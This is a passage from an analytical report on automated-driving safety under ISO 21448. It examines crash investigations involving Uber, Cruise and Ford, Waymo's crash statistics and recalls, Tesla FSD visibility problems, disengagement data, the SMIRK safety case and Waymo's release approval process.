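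The triggering condition was a person on the ground, partly under the car. The misjudged impact and the unrecognised legs were performance insufficiencies. The rule for side impacts was an insufficiency of specification, because it let the car move without confirming that nobody was underneath. Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but a driverless car's rules have to require that check first. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

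### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Within eight days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system, was steering. Three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
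| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h (roadworks) |
| Stationary vehicles | One, in the centre lane | Two, in the left lane |
| Driver | Looking mainly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to limit needless braking, because the system can misidentify a distant sign or bridge as a stopped car. But BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 129 km/h, so between those two speeds drivers can take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control does not respond to such vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention the 105 km/h limit.

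The car also had automatic emergency braking, which according to the manual could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. It braked only if the combined radar and camera data gave a confidence of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5. The Philadelphia log shows that two seconds before impact, the sensors detected a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. They then detected nothing for about a second. At 0.4 seconds before impact, they detected a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0. Yet an image from the car's camera, taken one second before impact, shows the stopped car about 30 metres away.

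The cruise-control rule probably made little difference in Philadelphia, because detection came so late that even full braking for the last 0.4 seconds would have reduced the impact speed by only about 14 km/h. The rule's effect in San Antonio is unknown. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. If the sensors detected the stopped car early, the rule may have prevented the cruise control from slowing the vehicle.

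The driver monitoring failed in a different way in each crash. In San Antonio the driver got two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for a total of about one second. The system gave no further warning because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its five-second timer. In Philadelphia the driver apparently held her phone up in front of her, and the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. In both cases the system rated the driver as attentive because it measured eye direction, as specified, which was a poor substitute for measuring attention.

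NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The contributing factors included the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle in San Antonio and, in Philadelphia, speeding that Ford's system had permitted. NTSB recommended that Ford:

- detect many short distractions that add up, and phones held in the line of sight
- make emergency braking a condition for using BlueCruise, since drivers could switch it off
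- use speed tolerances that prevent excessive speeding, since drivers could set the speed-limiting cruise control up to 32 km/h over the limit

It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can do, and asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record data about the automation.

### Rules that left the situation out

The table places the four cases on the standard's causal chain.

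| | Tempe | Delray Beach | San Francisco | San Antonio and Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | Jaywalkers left out, position history discarded, hard braking withheld | Emergency braking not meant for crossing traffic, use allowed where traffic crosses | Car pulls over without checking for a person underneath | Cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 105 km/h |
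| Performance insufficiency | Unstable classification | Lorry not tracked consistently | Impact misjudged, legs not recognised | Stopped car detected too late (Philadelphia) |
| Triggering condition | Person pushing a bicycle across the road | Trailer across the lane | Person partly under the car | Vehicle stopped in a fast lane at night |
| Hazardous behaviour | No hard braking | No braking | Driving on after the impact | No braking |
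| Human part | Operator watching a show | Driver inattentive | Nobody in the car | Drivers distracted, one also drunk |
| Scenario known beforehand | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

Every case has an entry in both of the first two rows, so a perception failure is at best a partial explanation, and it matters which part a maker fixes. A better classifier would have helped in Tempe, but it would eventually have misclassified some other object, and the software would again have discarded that object's history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which protects against classification errors nobody has yet seen.

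The Ford rule is harder to judge. Tesla's and Uber's specifications left out something common on their roads, while Ford had considered stationary vehicles and decided to ignore them at high speed. ISO's definition covers this too, since even a complete specification can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Ford also had a valid reason for the rule, since needless braking is itself a hazard. The problem is that Ford allowed hands-free steering at the same speeds, which makes the driver less likely to brake for a stationary vehicle when the system does not.

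### What an investigation can establish

Investigators needed the test car's log, which recorded nearly everything, to learn how Uber's software lost track of a woman it had detected 5.6 seconds before impact. Statistics could not have revealed this. Production cars record much less, and missing data from the San Antonio crash left a central question unanswered.

A case report cannot establish how often similar crashes happen. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Other crashes may never have come to anyone's attention. When Cruise issued its recall, it published an estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 16 to 160 million km, but that figure did not come from the crash itself.

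A clean record before a crash is weak evidence of safety. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The loop is 18 km long, so they covered at most about 900,000 km. By the zero-event rule, that distance without a death would show only, at 95% confidence, that deaths occur less than once per 300,000 km. A system about 500 times as deadly as American drivers could have had the same record. The operators were also there to prevent crashes, so the record reflects the combined performance of the car and the operator.

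Evidence on whether another design would have done better in the Tempe crash comes from two simulations and a track test. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensor performance. A British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle is better evidence because it used a real car of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber simulated its own revised software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the weakest evidence of the three because Uber's engineers knew exactly which crash the software had to prevent.

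Such tests also don't measure whether the change causes more false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. Its result is therefore little evidence of what would happen at 72 km/h, the speed in Tempe.

NTSB compared the Ford crashes with published test results and future rules. In the American and European tests of the time, cars approached a stationary car at no more than 80 km/h, far below the crash speeds. NHTSA's new braking rule will require cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 100 km/h. Above that speed, they must brake, but the rule doesn't specify by how much. NTSB calculated that a car in the San Antonio situation might hit at about 63 km/h instead of 120 km/h, but called the benefit speculative.

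### Would the analysis have found these scenarios?

Uber was able to anticipate jaywalkers without a formal method. Its training course taught operators to watch for them and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The city had also put up signs near the crash site forbidding people to cross. ISO's 2019 text, which appeared ten months after the crash, includes "behaviour of other road users" among the headings for an analyst's search. An analyst using it would almost certainly have listed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

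The mechanism is less obvious, because a list of scenarios would not show that a change of class erased an object's history. To find that, an analyst had to start from the component and examine what the path prediction does when the classifier changes an object's class. Clause 7 also calls for this kind of analysis, and a person pushing a bicycle is a natural test case because she resembles two classes at once. A careful team would plausibly have found the problem, but nothing in the investigation proves it.

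The hazard in the Delray Beach crash was already known from the earlier death. Ford's rule shows that its engineers knew stationary vehicles were a hazard, and the NTSB had already investigated a 2018 crash in which a Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California.

The San Francisco crash is the real test of hazard analysis before release, because few workshops would think of another car throwing a pedestrian under a robotaxi. Engineers using system-theoretic process analysis might have found the danger without imagining that sequence, by asking when the command "pull over" would be unsafe. That question could easily have led them to the case of somebody under the car. But this is easier to see after the crash, because investigators start from a known outcome and trace one path back, while engineers before release have a long list of conditions and don't know which ones will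 matter. Any of the 122 conditions from Zhu's workshops might look obvious after a death.

The standard should therefore be whether the makers would have ranked the scenario highly enough to change the car or delay its release, not just whether it was on the list. The record is discouraging, because Uber, Tesla and Ford all knew of the situation and relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle it.

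## Data from vehicles in service

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum. Clause 13 of the 2022 edition is meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it requires manufacturers to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, including checks on whether their estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Manufacturers must also watch for triggering conditions that nobody had listed, and act on what they find.

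Some estimates can be checked much faster with a fleet than with test drives. In the earlier example, 100,000 cars may together brake needlessly 10,000 times a year, or about 190 times a week. If the true rate is twice as high, the maker can expect about 380 cases in the first week, far too many to attribute to chance. This works only if the cars record every emergency braking and somebody can tell the needless ones from the justified ones, which usually requires sensor data.

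Missed objects are harder to count, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record the failure. The maker has to look for indirect signs, such as a driver who brakes hard while the detector reports a clear road. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so its maker depends more on complaints, crashes and conflicting sensor readings.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities and compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Its researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Waymo's latest update covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

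| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type. These are the largest groups:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
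| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In the study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% at intersections. These figures have hardly changed, although the mileage has grown almost fivefold. If the early results had been due to luck, they would probably have moved back towards the human rate with more driving.

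Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Needless braking typically causes harm through this kind of collision, so a SOTIF engineer would want to know why they happened. The published counts do not show this. They include all crashes regardless of fault, and they treat a robotaxi hit from behind after braking for a shadow the same as one hit while waiting at a red light.

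When Waymo compares its vehicles' crashes with those of human-driven vehicles, it counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records treat human-driven vehicles the same way. The comparison therefore leaves out a crash in which a robotaxi stops for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other.

### The choice of human drivers

For its benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 2.49 on the Los Angeles one, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and the two figures differ mostly because the human rates do.

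Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that is hit after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but looks twice as bad when compared with "one crash per 200 miles". Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. Crashes reported to police in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so critics who divide national crash totals by national mileage set the human rate far too low.

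NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The adjustment is uncertain because reporting habits differ between cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or crashes in which an airbag deployed, which probably favours human drivers in those comparisons.

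The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. But even if excluding all other drivers halved the human rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for a positive risk balance.

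Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Their concern about coverage is reasonable, because the comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any snow. None of these gaps seems large enough to reverse a reduction of about 80% on city streets. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA.

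### Serious injuries, deaths and software versions

Waymo's vehicles have driven enough miles to show a reduction in crashes with injuries of any kind. Based on 183 such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%, leaving aside the uncertainty about unreported crashes. Waymo has recorded only three crashes with serious injuries. An exact Poisson interval, the method Waymo uses for its rates, puts the expected number between 0.6 and 8.8, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count could rise because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

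Results for single cities can be much weaker than they look. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 15% chance of having none.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles and would have a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately.

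All these figures pool every software version since the service began. In an example on the same page, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. In the roughly 200 million miles since then, it had about 46 more, or 0.23 per million. The pooled rate of 0.29 describes neither period well. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the fleet has also moved into new areas, so better software may not be the only reason.

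Data from earlier software releases are a poor guide to the next one, which could contain a new error. Crash counts would reveal such an error slowly. At its average rate, Waymo would have about three injury crashes in a week of 4 million miles, so a release that doubled the rate could run for several weeks before the increase stood out. A maker therefore needs evidence about each release before installing it in cars.

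### What Waymo's recalls revealed

A fleet with a low crash rate can still handle some scenarios badly, and recalls reveal some of them. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and a report to NHTSA, and the cars stay on the road.

The date of a recall can be misleading, because the company may already have replaced the affected software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 1,212 Waymo driving systems that had trouble with gates and chains. Waymo filed the report in May 2025, but it covers only software older than the 7 November 2024 release, which Waymo had replaced six months before the recall.

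The table shows four later recalls:

| Recall | What the cars did | Known events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus still showed its stop signals | Several | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed, then drove into standing water on faster roads | 1 | Limits in bad weather, map changes |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 13 | Software update |
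| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car that did not remain stopped for a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five later violations before Waymo announced the recall. Waymo was also asked to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

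NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off too early. They had apparently recognised that they needed to stop, so the weakness was at least partly in the decision to continue, and more training images of school buses might not have helped. Waymo had installed the update on every affected car by the time it filed the report, but this does not show that the update worked.

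**Flooded roads.** A single event led Waymo to recall 3,791 systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Waymo changed its operations the same day. The report lists weather limits and map changes as interim measures while Waymo worked on a final remedy. In SOTIF terms, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain and left the functional insufficiency to be corrected later. A few months without a repeat would not be evidence that either measure works if those months were dry.

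Freeway construction zones are the best test of whether a fix held, and it did not. The Washington Times (2026) lists the events behind the June recall of 3,871 vehicles: one entry into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, which looks like an insufficiency of specification, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a performance insufficiency. From 16 June, Waymo installed an update to detect and avoid such zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

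California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after three of its cars entered a road closure near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt of freeway rides in California that year.

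Waymo's November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the company had no final fix when it filed the recall (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It filed another recall at the same time, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

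The June update may well have worked for the closures Waymo had studied. Construction crews arrange cones, signs and barriers in many ways, and, as with the rare surprises in Koopman's example, each arrangement can be a new triggering condition for the same hazardous behaviour.

The 13 entries before June also happened on only three dates. All the cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next to arrive. Engineers who treated the entries as 13 independent events would overestimate how much they had learned about construction zones, and the Poisson formula behind the zero-event rule would not apply.

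These entries don't affect Waymo's crash comparison, because they happened on freeways and, as far as Waymo reported, none led to a crash. A maker that monitored only crashes would have missed them. Clause 13 is much more useful if the maker also monitors hazardous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Waymo owns its cars and can inspect them after every event, whereas Tesla sells its cars to the public, which makes monitoring harder. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes using cameras alone, under the driver's supervision. A separate function should detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver.

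NHTSA began investigating that function in October 2024, after four crash reports. When it closed the first phase in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

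These are known scenarios. In ISO's 2019 example of a dazzled camera, the car falls back on radar and other sensors, but Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The crashes revealed a weakness in relying on the driver as a safeguard, because a driver who gets no warning has no particular reason to take over.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the warning function the next day. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work. Tesla analysed the nine crashes and found that the update might have made a difference in three. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so it had no basis for judging whether the update worked on the road.

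NHTSA's investigation is now an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far it can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A manufacturer that had followed Clause 7 would already have much of this information.

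NHTSA also asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show that radar would have prevented these crashes. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including those about that document and the individual crashes.

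Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate for FSD, because owners use it for only part of their driving. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply the denominator. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

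The missing data may include the worst crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that transmits a car's data, as Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA. Outsiders see even less of the data. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about what caused the crashes. Before a maker treats a lack of reports from its fleet as evidence of safety, it has to show that its cars would have reported a problem.

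### Disengagements in California

Companies that test automated cars on California's roads report disengagements to the DMV each year. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off or the safety driver takes over. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so they might reveal weaknesses sooner.

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as system faults did. The most common problems were perception errors, such as missed, phantom or misclassified objects, and errors in the planned path. These results support the standard's basic premise that a system can be hazardous even when no component has failed.

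The ratio of five to one is much less reliable than the general finding. Companies describe disengagements in varying detail, and Fu and colleagues say the reports are often ambiguous. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only when a report clearly stated one. If a company writes only that the planner chose an unwanted path, a reader cannot tell whether the cause was a programming error or a limit of the algorithm.

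Because the wording of the DMV reports is vague, Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, about ten hours in all, and compared the street with what the car's display showed. They found 71 scenarios with an insufficiency and judged that 62 could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or if other road users had behaved differently. The types of problem were similar to those in the DMV reports. But people tend to publish drives in which something happens, so finding 71 scenarios in ten hours does not show how often they occur in ordinary driving, and the count of 62 depends on the researchers' judgement of what would have happened.

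Disengagement counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads. The counts are least informative about the most dangerous perception errors. If neither the car nor the safety driver notices a pedestrian, there is no disengagement, and nobody files a report unless the car hits the pedestrian.

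## Complete safety arguments and interviews with engineers

Hazard tables, track tests and crash counts each support only part of the claim that a car is safe enough. A safety case joins them into one argument, but carmakers rarely publish theirs. The most complete public safety case is for a system that has never been in a real car. Waymo has published a detailed account of how it approves its driverless cars, but left out the numbers.

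### SMIRK, a system that brakes in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the code, data and safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. They followed a draft of ISO 21448 for the whole system and used AMLAS for the learned detector. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, requires 34 items of evidence and argument.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately very small. It covers single-lane country roads with clear markings, at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stays still or moves in a straight line.

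SMIRK first detects an object with radar. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a guard checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The guard is an autoencoder, like those used to detect unfamiliar scenes in other cars. If the detection passes this check and a final plausibility check (for example, that the pedestrian is on the ground), SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

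Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They adapted numerical requirements for both from earlier research on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them from a tolerable rate of injuries, so meeting the requirements would not by itself show that the residual risk is acceptable.

Scripts generated the data by moving eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, through the simulator. The network learned from figures of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not developed it then tested it on three new figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The table shows the results on the roughly 209,000 test images, some without a pedestrian.

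| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also placed every pedestrian within 13 centimetres of the true position, against a limit of 50, and was fast enough. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their results table uses a limit of 3% for sequences with repeated misses, whereas the written requirement allows only 1%. Neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement as written, because it exceeds the 1% limit with the guard and produces too many false positives without it.

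### The road worker

The guard rejected every cube and pyramid, as intended. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where they are most dangerous, and the road worker accounted for 92% of them.

Based on the published counts, SMIRK with the guard missed the road worker in roughly 8% of the images taken within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three pedestrian figures is only 3.2%. Borg and colleagues considered the child the most difficult case, so they checked it separately at each distance and found the results within the limits. They did not report the same check for the road worker.

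The guard probably treated people in work clothes as unfamiliar because the training data contained none. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the guard has rejected it, so a single bad frame can prevent braking for the rest of the approach. The Honda Accord in AAA's tests had a similar problem with people dressed as road workers.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal this weakness. Borg and colleagues ran 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations, and SMIRK braked in all of them. Only four involved the road worker, too few to rule out a problem that affects one image in twelve. In two other scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. These runs counted as passes because SMIRK only had to start braking.

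SMIRK shows that a team can write and publish a complete argument for a learned component, and that publishing it lets outsiders find a mismatch that the team's own reviews missed. It is much weaker evidence about real cars. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to a real car, and warn against using SMIRK on the road. The simulator contains only what a script puts there, so the detector never had to cope with unplanned animals, signs or shadows. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature.

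Liability may explain why so few safety cases are public. The project's industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named on anything that could imply responsibility, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses before it releases new software or hardware.

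| Criterion | What Waymo considers |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses, and measures against risks above the target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and its consequences |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any that fail |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' mistakes, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
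| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
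| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | New problems in cars already in service |

Waymo makes a qualitative judgement from the twelve results because, as Favarò and colleagues write, nobody can currently add up risks from so many different sources. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, but a single event has been enough to block a release.

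The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can cap the fleet's mileage, introduce the software gradually, exclude conditions such as denser fog, or allow more driving in one city than in another. A mileage cap limits the expected harm if the prediction is wrong.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but does not include them in the paper. The frequency above which it prioritizes a dangerous scenario appears only as "X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. According to Waymo (2025), there is still no consensus on how companies should decide that a car is ready. That is a fair reason not to propose universal limits, but it does not explain why Waymo did not publish its own.

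Outsiders can therefore check Waymo's crash record, but not whether Waymo predicted it correctly. If the company published its expected collision rate before each release, outsiders could use later data to test the approval method as well as the car. The record so far is consistent with an approval process that works well on average. But cars that had presumably passed such a review later drove past stopped school buses and into construction zones, even though compliance with traffic rules is one of the review's criteria.

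The testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety case programme. The audit took several months and compared the programme with industry standards and best practice, according to Waymo's statement in CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings not* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer said the audit covered the company's "methods and processes" (Waymo, 2025). The audit is evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and follows it, but the public cannot learn from it how much risk the procedure allows.

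### Compared with what ISO 21448 asks for

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 asks for more than SMIRK's authors could provide, and for much that Waymo keeps private.

| Part of the argument | SMIRK | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Public and very narrow | Set for each release |
| Hazard analysis | Two hazards, from one workshop | Covers functional insufficiencies and misuse, results private |
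| Acceptance criterion | Limits for the detector, none for harm | Comparison with human drivers and other targets, values private |
| Known hazardous scenarios | Results public | Methods public, most results private |
| Unknown hazardous scenarios | Hardly any possible in the simulator | Rate at which new severe scenarios appear, value private |
| Vehicles in service | None | Continuous monitoring |

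Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest part of the safety argument for a real car, and neither account fully addresses them. SMIRK avoids the problem by operating in a very limited environment. Waymo sensibly tracks how often it discovers new severe scenarios, but a falling rate could also mean that engineers are searching less thoroughly. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without the processes behind them.

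### What engineers find difficult

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. The practitioners worked for carmakers, suppliers and data-labelling companies, among others. The paper gives a total of 13 companies, but its participant list names only 11. "Requirements debt" is the backlog that builds up when engineers change a system without updating, testing or tracing its requirements.

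Engineers often change the software before they update the written limits for accuracy, prediction range and acceptable uncertainty. When a new camera has a different range or resolution, they have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data, and they sometimes postpone this. Nobody writes down the requirements for new abilities. For example, if a network starts to predict where a pedestrian will walk, testers can't judge the predictions until someone decides how early and how accurate they must be.

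One machine-learning engineer said that a new version may get worse in one respect if a more important improvement justifies it. SMIRK's guard involved this kind of trade-off, since it cut false positives by 93% but missed the road worker more often. ISO 21448 also limits the risk to specific road users, so engineers need separate results for each group before they accept such a trade-off.

The study provides little evidence about how companies use SOTIF. Saeeda and Abraham quote only one participant on it, an architect who explains the term but not how the company applies it. They also wrongly describe ISO 21448 as covering functional safety and as limited to non-critical situations.

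In an earlier study, *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) asked more directly about both standards. They interviewed eight people, including a verification engineer, a function developer and a product manager. They report that a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 takes several weeks to months, and that even a slight change to a function's speed range can require revising it. When a function changes, engineers also have to check its SOTIF acceptance criteria and validation targets.

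Companies may therefore collect many changes before analysing them together. This saves work but delays improvements and the field data that engineers need for later improvements. Nouri and colleagues also found that functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity can require conflicting designs, so engineers who make a change for one may have to repeat the analysis for the others.

*On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri and Berger, 2023) found that system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assumes conditions that car development does not fully meet, because the work is distributed and takes place at several levels of design. This may be a particular problem for perception, where a supplier may know the detector's weaknesses while only the carmaker knows how the planner will use the detector's output.

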